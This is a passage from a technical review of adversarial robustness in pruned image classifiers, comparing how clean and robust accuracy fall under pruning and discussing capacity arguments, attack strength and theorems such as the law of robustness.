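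Adversarial retraining repaired most of this. With 90% of its single weights pruned, the wide residual network recovered to 84.5% clean and 39.7% robust accuracy, so robustness still lagged. With filter pruning, however, the order reversed after retraining, and both networks lost a larger share of their clean accuracy than of their robust accuracy. With 90% of its filters removed, VGG16 fell from 81.6% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy to 69.0% and 41.6%, losing 15% of the former and 4% of the latter. The wide residual network lost 24% and 19%. These tests used ten steps of PGD, a fairly weak attack, and at 75% filter pruning VGG16 scored 47.6% under attack, more than before pruning. But the HYDRA paper repeated filter pruning on VGG16 with 50 steps, and removing half the filters by magnitude again reduced clean accuracy by a slightly larger share (37%) than robust accuracy (33%). Wang and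 colleagues saw the same reversal in their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

Clean accuracy may be more fragile in adversarially trained networks. When Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to prune 99% of a VGG16 with standard training, its clean accuracy fell 4.7 points, from 95.1% to 90.4%. The adversarially trained VGG16 lost 9.5 points, from 82.7% to 73.2%. At 95% pruning, the standard network lost 0.5 points and the adversarially trained one lost 3.8. For a wide residual network at 99% pruning, the losses were 4.6 and 10.0 points. Ye and colleagues saw the same difference when they narrowed their networks.

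The newer S2AP experiments contradict this. Piras and colleagues found that between 80% and 99% pruning with HYDRA, ResNet18 lost 4.7 points of clean accuracy with standard training and only 0.2 with adversarial training. For VGG16, the losses were 5.1 and 2.0 points. The same experiments also include one of the clearest cases of robustness falling first. Pruning 99% of the adversarially trained ResNet18 reduced clean accuracy from 81.6% to 80.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.4% to 36.1%. No reasonable tolerance would reverse that order, and the 13.3-point loss is far larger than the spread between runs.

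Yet in the benchmark table above, which also comes from Piras's group, the same method, architecture and images gave losses of 7.1 and 8.1 points. The networks differed in how they were trained before and after pruning, and that difference seems to be enough to determine whether clean accuracy falls along with robustness or stays the same. The S2AP result also does not hold for every architecture. A wide residual network in the same experiments lost 9.0 points of clean accuracy and 7.8 of robust accuracy.

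### Where the images lie

A simple calculation can produce all of these orders. It is an illustration, and nobody has shown that pruning works this way. Define an image's margin $m$ as its distance from the nearest point where the network gives a wrong label, with zero for images the network already gets wrong. Clean accuracy is then the share of images with $m > 0$, and robust accuracy the share with $m > \epsilon$. If compression shortens every margin by a small amount $\delta$, then

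$$\text{clean loss} = P(0 < m \le \delta), \qquad \text{robust loss} = P(\epsilon < m \le \epsilon + \delta)$$

When compression shrinks margins, images with margins just above zero become misclassified, which lowers clean accuracy, and images with margins just above $\epsilon$ become vulnerable to attack, which lowers robust accuracy. Which accuracy falls first depends on how many images are in each group.

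The numbers in this example come from HYDRA's VGG16, with distances in steps of 1/255, so that $\epsilon$ is 8. If the PGD result is treated as exact, 30.8% of test images have margins between 0 and 8. The example also assumes that the density of margins changes linearly over that range and slightly beyond it, and that compression shortens every margin by one step.

| Density of images at distance 8, compared with 0 | Clean loss | Robust loss |
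|---|---|---|
| half | 5.0 points (6.0%) | 2.4 points (4.6%) |
| equal | 3.9 points (4.7%) | 3.9 points (7.4%) |
| double | 2.7 points (3.3%) | 5.3 points (10.2%) |

For small changes, which accuracy falls faster depends on the ratio of the density of images at $\epsilon$ to the density at zero. If the ratio is above 1, robust accuracy loses both more points and a larger share of its starting value. If the ratio is below $R_0/C_0$, here 0.63, clean accuracy loses more by both measures. In between, clean accuracy loses more points but robust accuracy loses the larger share, as in several rows of the benchmark table.

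The "equal" row has 78.9% clean and 48.1% robust accuracy, close to the 78.9% and 48.7% of HYDRA's network at 95% pruning. The match is less impressive than it looks because a shift of one step happens to fit the clean figure, which leaves only the robust figure as a test.

The densities can in principle be measured. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every limit. The curve of robust accuracy against the limit starts at clean accuracy and falls most steeply where most margins lie. Piras and colleagues drew such curves for three pruning methods and found that the most robust network depended on the limit. HARP was usually ahead for small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow window around 8/255, and HYDRA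 beyond it. A study that tests only 8/255 measures one point on this curve, and its answer about which accuracy falls first may not hold at another limit.

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, tested the part of the calculation that concerns clean accuracy. They took twelve CIFAR-10 networks pruned with HYDRA, ATMC and the method of Ye and colleagues, and used a minimum-distance attack to estimate how far each test image was from the unpruned network's decision boundary. The images that the unpruned network got right and the pruned one got wrong were mostly close to that boundary. A randomly chosen image of this kind had an 89% to 96% chance, depending on the network, of being nearer to the boundary than a randomly chosen image that the pruned network still got right.

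The study also shows that pruning moves the boundary in both directions, so a calculation that assumes a uniform shift can at best describe the average. In HYDRA's VGG16 at 95% pruning, 4.9% of images went from right to wrong and 1.1% went from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.8 points. In one ATMC network, more images improved than got worse.

Piras and colleagues did not count the images whose margins fell below $\epsilon$, so the other half of the calculation is untested. How the margins shrink matters a good deal. If compression reduced each margin by the same percentage, an image close to the boundary would move only slightly and stay on the correct side. Clean accuracy would not fall, but robust accuracy would, because every margin that had been just above $\epsilon$ would drop below it.

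### Stronger attacks on pruned networks

All of this assumes that the measured robust accuracy is right, but PGD can greatly overstate it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* reports a CIFAR-10 network, defended by a method other than adversarial training, with 90.2% accuracy under PGD. Dividing the network's class scores by a million doesn't change its predictions, but lowers the accuracy measured by PGD to as little as 2.5%. The paper's new attack lowers accuracy to 0.3%.

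Sehwag and colleagues found no sign that pruning made this problem worse in HYDRA's VGG16. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 3.6 points more than PGD did in the unpruned network and by 3.9 points more in the 95% pruned one. Running PGD from 100 random starting points lowered it by a further 0.7 and 0.6 points. The stronger attacks therefore reduce robust accuracy by about the same amount in both networks and don't change the order.

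Other methods did worse in *Samples on Thin Ice*, where Piras and colleagues ran a more thorough version of AutoAttack on 1,000 test images for each of the twelve networks. Robust accuracy was lower than the reported figure for all but one network, and the drop was larger at 95% pruning than at 90% in all six pairs. For a ResNet18 compressed with ATMC, the reported robust accuracy rises from 41.8% to 42.8% between those two levels, but under AutoAttack it falls from 36.9% to 35.7%. Both networks made with the method of Ye and colleagues also show a rise in the reported figures and a fall under AutoAttack.

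A sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so any single reversal is weak evidence, but reversals in all six pairs are less likely to be chance. They suggest that weaker attacks underestimated the robustness lost between 90% and 95% pruning. The study did not run the same test on the unpruned networks, so it can't show how much these attacks underestimated the loss over the whole range.

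## The case that a robust classifier needs a larger network

The usual explanation for why robust accuracy falls early comes from Mądry and colleagues, who concluded that a network needs "significantly larger capacity" to withstand strong attacks than to label ordinary images correctly. Pruning removes capacity, so on this view robustness should fall first.

### Points and boxes

A simple boundary, such as a straight line, may separate two classes of points. A robust classifier must also correctly label every point the attacker can reach, which under an $\ell_\infty$ limit means a box around each original point. The line may cut through some of these boxes, and if no other straight line separates the boxes by class, the boundary has to bend.

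Whether a robust classifier needs a larger network can depend on how far the attacker can move each point. In a small example, two red points lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a blue point lies at (2, 1), so a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the colours. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to a fixed limit, each point can move anywhere within a square centred on it. When the limit is below 0.5, the squares stay on their own sides of the line, so the line is already robust. At a limit of 0.7, the red squares reach up to height 0.7 and the blue square reaches down to 0.3. No line can then separate them, because any line with both red squares on one side also has everything between them on that side, including the bottom of the blue square. A V-shaped boundary with its tip at (2, −0.5) and arms rising at 45 degrees does separate them, but a network needs hidden units to represent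 the V, whereas it needs none for a line.

### Experiments with network size

Mądry and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST. They started with a network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then doubled its size four times. The smallest networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3, although standard training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

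The CIFAR-10 experiment compared a residual network with a version ten times wider, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. Perturbations were limited to 8/255. The training loss was measured on the kind of images used in training.

| Training | Measure | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean accuracy | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| | accuracy under FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| | accuracy under PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
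| | training loss | 0.00357 | 0.00371 |
| PGD | clean accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| | accuracy under FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| | accuracy under PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| | training loss | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

The training losses are the best evidence here for the capacity explanation. With standard training, both networks fit their training images almost perfectly. With PGD training, the narrow network's loss of 1.11 means that it typically gave the correct label a probability of about 33%, compared with about 98% for the wide network. The narrow network could fit the images but, at least as trained, couldn't fit the boxes of allowed perturbations around them.

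Much less of this advantage carried over to new images. On the test set, the wide network gained only 2.1 percentage points of robust accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, while its clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points. Going from the wide network to the narrow one cuts clean accuracy by 9.0% and robust accuracy by 4.6% in relative terms, so clean accuracy falls faster in one of the founding experiments for the capacity explanation.

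*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) found a similar imbalance in networks trained to minimize the sum of the loss on clean images and a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The wider network had a lower clean loss but a higher penalty, so its predictions were less stable under attack. Its robust accuracy can still be higher because it labels more clean images correctly.

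Earlier results from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, fit the capacity explanation better. They took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and trained each version with and without adversarial examples. Clean accuracy kept rising with size, so they measured robustness by the ratio of accuracy on adversarial examples to accuracy on clean ones. With adversarial training, this ratio rose consistently with size, and at twice the usual width it approached 1 under one-step attacks. Without adversarial training, an intermediate size was the most robust.

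But these networks had learned to resist only one-step attacks. Under one iterative attack with a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained Inception v3 scored 3.0%. The ratio still tended to rise with size under iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but it never came close to 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, without benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. That was too pessimistic, because the ResNet50 that Sehwag and colleagues later pruned is about as large as Inception v3 and had 32.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255 before pruning.

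The training mix may explain why the ratio rose with network size for Kurakin and colleagues but fell for Mądry and colleagues. Kurakin and colleagues left half the images in each batch clean and gave the adversarial ones less weight, which may have protected clean accuracy in their smaller networks. The same may have happened in the MNIST experiments of Wang and colleagues.

### From network size to pruning

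Ye and colleagues applied the argument to compression. On MNIST, standard training reached 98.25% clean accuracy at the smallest width they tried, while adversarial training from scratch needed four times that width to work at all. A device that can hold an accurate network may therefore be too small for a robust one. They also found fewer near-zero weights in an adversarially trained VGG16 than in a standard one, which suggests that the robust network has less spare capacity.

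*Deadwooding* (2022), a paper on pruning robust networks, argues that pruning simplifies the decision boundary, so images near it are more likely to end up on the wrong side when an attacker moves them. The paper's drawing of a curved boundary and a straighter one illustrates this idea but doesn't test it.

In the example with three points, pruning away the hidden units leaves a network with only a straight line as its boundary. A line at height 0.8 still labels all three points correctly and keeps both red boxes entirely on the correct side, but the attacker can now push the blue point across it. Clean accuracy stays at 100%, while robust accuracy falls to 67%.

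Real networks need not follow this order. Mądry and colleagues thought that their small networks had sacrificed clean accuracy to get any robustness at all. Wang and colleagues later suggested something similar about their pruned CIFAR-10 network. Whether accuracy or robustness falls first therefore also depends on the training loss, and adversarial retraining does not separately reward accuracy on clean images.

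### Larger starting networks and larger perturbation limits

If the capacity explanation is right, a network that starts out larger should tolerate more pruning. The critical compression ratio should also fall as the perturbation limit grows, because the decision boundary must bend more to avoid larger boxes.

Ye and colleagues pruned networks of several widths, so we can check the effect of each halving of width. The table gives the fraction of each type of accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10. Each row starts from a network trained at the larger width.

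| Width before and after | ResNet18, clean / robust | LeNet, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| full to half | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| half to a quarter | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 1.01 |
| a quarter to an eighth | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| an eighth to a sixteenth | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.94 |

Larger networks tolerated halving better, and the final accuracy depended almost entirely on the final size. ResNet18 pruned to a sixteenth of full width had between 37.8% and 38.0% robust accuracy, whether it started at an eighth, a quarter, half or full width, as one would expect if size were the limit. But clean accuracy also barely varied, from 64.2% to 64.5%, and in LeNet it usually fell by a larger fraction than robust accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence that size limits adversarially trained networks in general than that it limits robustness in particular.

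In HYDRA's results, the larger network in each of two architecture families also kept more of its robustness after pruning. At 90% pruning, the wide residual network WRN-28-10 lost 0.3 points of robust accuracy. For WRN-28-4, which is less than half as wide, Sehwag and colleagues report a loss of 1.4 points in their text, though their table implies 2.0. With CROWN-IBP training and 95% pruning, verified accuracy fell from 42.0% to 40.0% in CNN-small and rose from 45.5% to 46.2% in CNN-large.

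The larger network can be compressed by a higher ratio, but its advantage disappears when both networks are pruned to about the same number of weights. CNN-small at 90% pruning keeps about 21,000 weights and has 42.9% verified accuracy, while CNN-large at 99% pruning keeps about 24,600 and has 39.4%.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how much pruning different architectures tolerate. VGG16 has 15.3 million weights and WRN-28-4 has 6.1 million, but at 99% pruning with HYDRA on CIFAR-10, VGG16 kept 80% of its robust accuracy and WRN-28-4 kept 83%. The pruned WRN-28-4 was also more robust in absolute terms, with 47.3% robust accuracy against 41.7%. Either capacity is something other than parameter count, or the arrangement of the weights matters more than their number.

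Few pruning studies vary the perturbation limit, so there is less evidence about its effect. The best comparison is the HYDRA appendix experiment on VGG4, if standard training counts as a limit of zero. The sparse network reached 0.92 of the dense network's accuracy at a limit of zero, 0.79 at 2/255 and 0.74 at 8/255.

The order is as predicted, but most of the drop comes between limits of zero and 2/255, and raising the limit fourfold from there adds only another 0.05. Some of that 0.05 may arise only because the loss is measured as a share of the starting robust accuracy, which is lower at a larger limit. Sehwag and colleagues don't report the percentage-point losses that would settle this.

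### Wide networks and failed attacks

Some of the apparent benefit of width comes from attacks that fail for numerical reasons. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) used standard training on small convolutional networks of different widths for CIFAR-10. Under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.0, the network with 16 times the basic width was 10.14 percentage points more accurate than the basic network. After they corrected the attack, the difference fell to 0.41 points.

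The main fault was the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein also described, caused here by a loss too close to zero. Lee and Chandrakasan fixed this by aiming the attack at the second most likely label, for which the loss is large. They also replaced the sharp corners in the network's functions with smooth curves when calculating gradients. The fault had inflated the measured robustness of wide networks more than that of narrow ones.

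The ordinary attack also exaggerated the effect of pruning on robustness, making it look harmful or helpful depending on how the network was trained. When Lee and Chandrakasan pruned a wide residual network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), its accuracy dropped by more than 25 points under the ordinary attack but by less than one under the corrected attack. With weight decay, pruning seemed to raise accuracy under attack by 3.5 points, but the correction reduced this gain to less than 0.4.

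Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, also found that adding filters to networks with standard training helped against FGSM and PGD, but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack uses the difference between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, so it doesn't stall when the loss is near zero. They found that gradients with respect to the image shrink as networks widen, and concluded that extra capacity gives no real robustness.

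All of these networks had standard training, however, and adversarially trained networks are much less prone to the fault. Lee and Chandrakasan's correction lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 65.58% to 64.82%, at a limit of 4/255. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, making an adversarially trained WideResNet-34 five times wider raised its accuracy under four different attacks:

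| Attack | Width 1 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.92% | 54.50% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.95% | 53.14% |
| Fast adaptive boundary | 44.31% | 52.13% |
| Square (uses no gradients) | 49.25% | 56.79% |

The gain is smallest under PGD, so failed PGD attacks can't be what produced it.

One set of results conflicts with the others. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compares a large WRN-34-10 with a small ResNet-20, both adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The large network was slightly more accurate under PGD (44.45% against 43.12%) but much less accurate under a Carlini–Wagner attack (26.58% against 39.78%). This is weak evidence against a benefit from width, because the networks differ in more than size and the large network's 18-point gap between attacks is unusual for an adversarially trained network. By comparison, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues scored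 45.8% under PGD and 46.8% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The result is still a reason to test wide networks with more than one attack.

### Bends, weights and training

Even if a robust boundary has to bend more, it need not take more weights to describe. Take the function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second half:

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

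Two hidden units are enough to compute it. Feeding the output back in as the input doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten such layers, with 20 units in all, produce a zigzag of 1,024 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same zigzag. The number of bends is therefore a poor guide to the number of weights unless the architecture is fixed.

The boundary may not need to bend more. In the example with three points, a well-placed line is robust up to a limit of 0.5. A standard network might separate the same points with a line that passes very close to one of them, and moving that line would make it robust without extra capacity. The drawing doesn't show whether real images are crowded enough to require bending at 8/255, which is an empirical question. Defenders of the capacity explanation can cite theorems in which fitting balls takes more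 parameters than fitting points, but these theorems concern the worst arrangement of the data.

A more damaging objection concerns the MNIST networks that gave every image the same label. Ye and colleagues adversarially trained the same smallest architecture from scratch, with 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units, and it also stayed at 11.35% clean and robust accuracy. But when they pruned a network eight times as wide down to that shape, it reached 97.31% clean and 92.16% robust accuracy. The small network could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training from scratch had failed to find one.

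Ye and colleagues conclude that the extra size helps during training, because large networks are less likely to get stuck. This differs from the claim that a robust classifier itself needs a larger network. If the extra weights are needed only during training, removing them afterwards should do little harm, and a fall in robustness after pruning would need another explanation.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) also suggests that some small networks underperform because of how they were trained. It reports that a carefully tuned low-capacity CIFAR-10 model was competitive with the defence of Mądry and colleagues under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. When the attacker could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, the small model was more robust to medium and large perturbations. The comparison predates AutoAttack, so it would need repeating with stronger attacks.

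The evidence that small networks lack the capacity for robustness is stronger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, since pruning ResNet18 to a sixteenth of its width gave about 38% robust accuracy from every starting size. That figure might still depend on the pruning method as well as the size. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned 99% of the weights from an adversarially trained VGG16, the network had 34.1% robust accuracy with the method of Ye and colleagues and 37.9% with HYDRA.

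## What theorems say about the size of a robust network

Only a proof can show that no small robust network exists, because an experiment can show only that one method failed to produce one. Several groups have proved lower limits on the size of a network that fits its training points robustly, usually as a formula in the number of training points $n$ and the number of values in each input $d$. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072. Most of these formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so putting these numbers into them gives orders of magnitude at best.

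### Fitting balls instead of points

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares ordinary interpolation with robust interpolation. For any $n$ points more than $2\delta$ apart, with any choice of plus and minus labels, ordinary interpolation requires a class of classifiers to contain one that labels every point correctly. Robust interpolation requires one that also gives the correct label everywhere within a distance $\delta$ of each point.

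Robust interpolation provably requires a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. For ordinary interpolation, a four-layer network with order $n$ parameters is enough, and its VC dimension is at most order $n \log n$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 150 million and $n \log n$ is about 540,000.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, explain where the factor $d$ comes from. They take two training points with opposite labels whose balls almost touch, and place $d$ probe points near the gap, each a short step from the midpoint along a different coordinate axis. Tilting the line between the training points changes which ball each probe falls in. In two dimensions, one probe lies to the right of the midpoint and the other above it. If the plus point is to the upper right and the minus point to the lower left,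 both probes are in the plus ball. If the plus point is to the lower right and the minus point to the upper left, only the right-hand probe is. In $d$ dimensions, each possible labelling of the $d$ probes comes from some tilt, and a robust classifier has to reproduce that labelling. The $n$ training points form $n/2$ such pairs, which gives $nd/2$ probes that the network class can label in every possible way.

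This argument works only if the balls almost touch. Kim and colleagues measure the size of the balls by a robustness ratio $\rho$, which is the radius divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. The closest balls with different labels touch when $\rho = 1$. The full factor of $d$ applies once $\rho$ reaches $\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$, which is 0.9998 in CIFAR-10's dimension. For smaller $\rho$, they prove that the VC dimension must be at least order $n/(1-\rho^2)$, which is only $1.3n$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and $5.3n$ at $\rho = 0.9$.

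The VC dimension of a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers can be estimated as $WL\log W$. For the VGG16 in HYDRA's experiments, this estimate is about 4 billion before pruning and 29 million after 99% pruning. Taken at face value, it falls from far above $nd$ to well below it, so the pruned network would be too small to robustly interpolate every set of 50,000 points. This supports the capacity explanation only for the worst arrangement of points and labels. CIFAR-10 is a single arrangement whose labels follow visible patterns, so a network too small for the worst case may still be large enough for it.

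Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training brings the robust training loss close to zero if the network is wide enough. The width in their proof can grow exponentially with $d$, so the result is of little use for deciding how wide a real network should be.

### Robust memorisation

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a network can fit arbitrary labels on $n$ points with about $\sqrt{n}$ parameters, if the points are not too close together. For 50,000 points, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224, although the first layer also needs a weight for each input value. No construction can do much better, because a network's VC dimension grows at most as the square of its parameter count.

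Their network first projects all the points onto a line and divides the line into about $\sqrt{n}$ intervals. For each interval, the network has two weights that are very long whole numbers, whose digits store the positions and labels of the interval's points in sequence. Later layers read the digits in order until a position matches the input, then output that position's label.

Each of these weights needs about $\sqrt{n}$ bits, so the $\sqrt{n}$ weights still hold about $n$ bits in total. Vardi and colleagues prove that any network with only $n^{1-a}$ parameters, for any $a$ up to one half, must use about $n^a$ bits per weight. Memorising 50,000 arbitrary plus or minus labels takes 50,000 bits, so a network with 32-bit weights needs at least 50,000/32, or about 1,600, of them.

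Robust memorisation means fitting every training point correctly together with a ball around it. Kim and colleagues worked out how many parameters are enough for this at each robustness ratio, using ordinary straight-line distance:

| Robustness ratio $\rho$ | Range for CIFAR-10 | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5n\sqrt{d})$ | up to 0.00000007 | $\sqrt{n}$ |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt{d})$ | up to 0.0036 | $n\, d^{1/4} \rho^{1/2}$ |
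| from there to 1 | up to 1 | $n\, d^2 \rho^4$ |

In the middle range, the network may mislabel part of each ball, but its designer can make that part as small as desired. An earlier construction by other researchers used about $nd^2$ parameters at any radius.

In the first range, robustness requires no extra parameters, but the balls are tiny. Two CIFAR-10 images can differ by at most 255 in each of 3,072 values, a straight-line distance of about 14,100. A ratio of 0.00000007 then allows a radius of at most 0.0005, which is 1/2,000 of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record in one pixel value. By contrast, a ball that contains every change of up to 8 per pixel value has a radius of 443 and a ratio of at least 0.06. The perturbation limits used in experiments therefore fall in the last range, where the number of parameters grows as the fourth power of the radius.

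Kim and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of parameters, of order

$$\left(\rho^2 \min(n,d) + 1\right)d \;+\; \min\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\, \sqrt{d}\right)\sqrt{n}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ with CIFAR-10's numbers, the lower limit is about 2.4 million parameters, while the construction uses about 29 billion. The true requirement could be anywhere in between.

Nearly all of the 2.4 million comes from the first term, which reflects a minimum width. Kim and colleagues prove this minimum using a data set with one label at the origin and the other at $d$ points, each one unit along a different axis. A first layer with $m$ units keeps only $m$ combinations of the $d$ input values, so the network gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in directions the layer discards. The discarded directions form a space of at least $d - m$ dimensions, and at least one of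 the $d$ points lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of it. The balls have radius $\rho/2$, so if $\sqrt{m/d}$ is less than $\rho$, the attacker can move that point and the origin until they differ only in discarded directions. A robust classifier therefore needs $m \ge \rho^2 d$, or 768 first-layer units at $\rho = 0.5$ in CIFAR-10's dimension, while the ordinary memoriser of Vardi and colleagues needs only one.

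The requirement is stricter for the $\ell_\infty$ limits common in experiments. For any $\rho$ above one half, some data set requires a first layer with at least $\min(n-1, d)$ units, which is 3,072 here.

These limits on width apply more directly to structured than to unstructured pruning. Kim and colleagues also count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros, so unstructured pruning doesn't lower their parameter count. They report that the number of nonzero weights required also grows with the radius.

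### The law of robustness

The best-known theorem in this area concerns how smoothly a network can fit its data. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network gives an image a score of 1 and its answer changes when the score reaches 0, a Lipschitz constant of 5 guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 1/5 can change the answer. A constant of 50 guarantees this only for perturbations shorter than 1/50.

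Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks with $p$ parameters and a single output. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some unpredictable noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the network's mean squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\gamma$, so that it has fitted part of the noise, then with high probability

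$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The weights must not be astronomically large, and the inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. In exact terms, for some constant $c$ and every function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

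$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition, as do points from a suitably scaled Gaussian distribution. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is easiest to follow if the labels are randomly 1 or −1 and we start with a single function $f$, fixed in advance. The average value of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. Suppose that label is −1. To fit a point labelled −1, $f$ must be at least 1 below its average there. By isoperimetry, the probability of this is about $e^{-d/L^2}$, leaving out constants. Around half of the $n$ points have this label, so the probability that $f$ fits all of them is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms, so the probability that any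 of them fits is at most about $e^{p - nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, so to fit the labels, $L$ must be at least $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 153.6 million. The table lists $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for HYDRA's VGG16 at each pruning level, next to the robust accuracy Sehwag and colleagues measured with PGD.

| Pruning | Weights left | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
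| none | 15.3 million | 3.2 | 51.9% |
| 90% | 1.53 million | 10.0 | 49.5% |
| 95% | 765,000 | 14.2 | 48.7% |
| 99% | 153,000 | 31.7 | 41.7% |

Removing 99% of the parameters raises the minimum Lipschitz constant tenfold, because the minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Measured robust accuracy falls by only about a fifth of its starting value. These results are compatible because a network's constant can be far above the minimum. If the unpruned VGG16 had a Lipschitz constant of 100, for example, it could keep that constant at every level in the table. Under the law, pruning has to make a network less smooth only if the network starts close to its minimum.

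Bubeck and Sellke also showed that their formula is nearly the best possible. Placing a gentle bump at each training point, with the height of its label, fits $n$ labels smoothly. Recording the bumps' positions and heights takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, and the Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$. With fewer parameters, one can first project the images onto $p/n$ dimensions, which is 306 for 15.3 million parameters, and place the bumps there. Projection moves the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about $\sqrt{3072/306}$, or 3.2. This matches the floor in the first row of the table.

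With between roughly $n$ and $nd$ parameters, a function can fit noisy labels but can't do so smoothly. For CIFAR-10, this range runs from about 50,000 to 154 million parameters, and the floor rises from about 1 at the largest size to 55 at the smallest. As a network shrinks through this range, it can still fit its training labels, but any fit must be steeper. This is the closest a theorem comes to predicting that robustness falls before accuracy.

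### Pruned and quantised networks under the law

Bubeck and Sellke prove a separate version of the law for sparse networks, which replaces $p$ with the number of nonzero weights and adds a logarithmic allowance for their positions. This version holds for every mask at once, so it applies however the mask is chosen. Training a small network to imitate a large one can lower the floor only by a factor logarithmic in the large network's size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes a 2024 refinement by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, whose effective parameter count includes the information the mask carries about the training data.

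The proof counts distinct functions, so it also applies to quantisation. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit weights cuts the logarithm of the number of possible networks to a quarter, which doubles the lower bound obtained by counting them.

The limit on the size of the weights matters for the same reason. Without it, one parameter would be enough, because a single real number with enough digits could select any function from an enormous list. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that evades the law this way. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks can't. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so each hidden unit adds a crease to the network's function. Creases in different places can't cancel each other out, so a smooth function can't have very sharp creases, however large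 the weights. With $k$ distinct creases, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/k}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

In Shmalo's count, two units that crease the function in the same place count as one. Removing one of them and adjusting the other to compensate leaves the function and its floor unchanged, so the pruning ratio alone doesn't determine how far the floor rises, even in a simple network.

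### How far the law applies to image classifiers

The constants omitted from the formula make a large difference. Peter proves a version with every constant explicit, though not optimised. For Gaussian inputs in the same number and dimension as CIFAR-10 and a single-output network of 153,000 weights, his lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.03. Two such inputs are typically about 1.4 apart, so a function that gives them the values 1 and −1 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4 anyway. For networks of practical size, the law shows how the bound scales but doesn't guarantee a useful value.

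The law also applies only to networks that fit some of the noise in their training labels, which means getting the training error below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used data sets are wrong. A heavily pruned network may never get its training error below that level. HYDRA's VGG16 at 99% pruning misclassifies more than a quarter of ordinary test images, and if it does about as badly on its training images, the law places no limit on its smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level might avoid the need for a large network.

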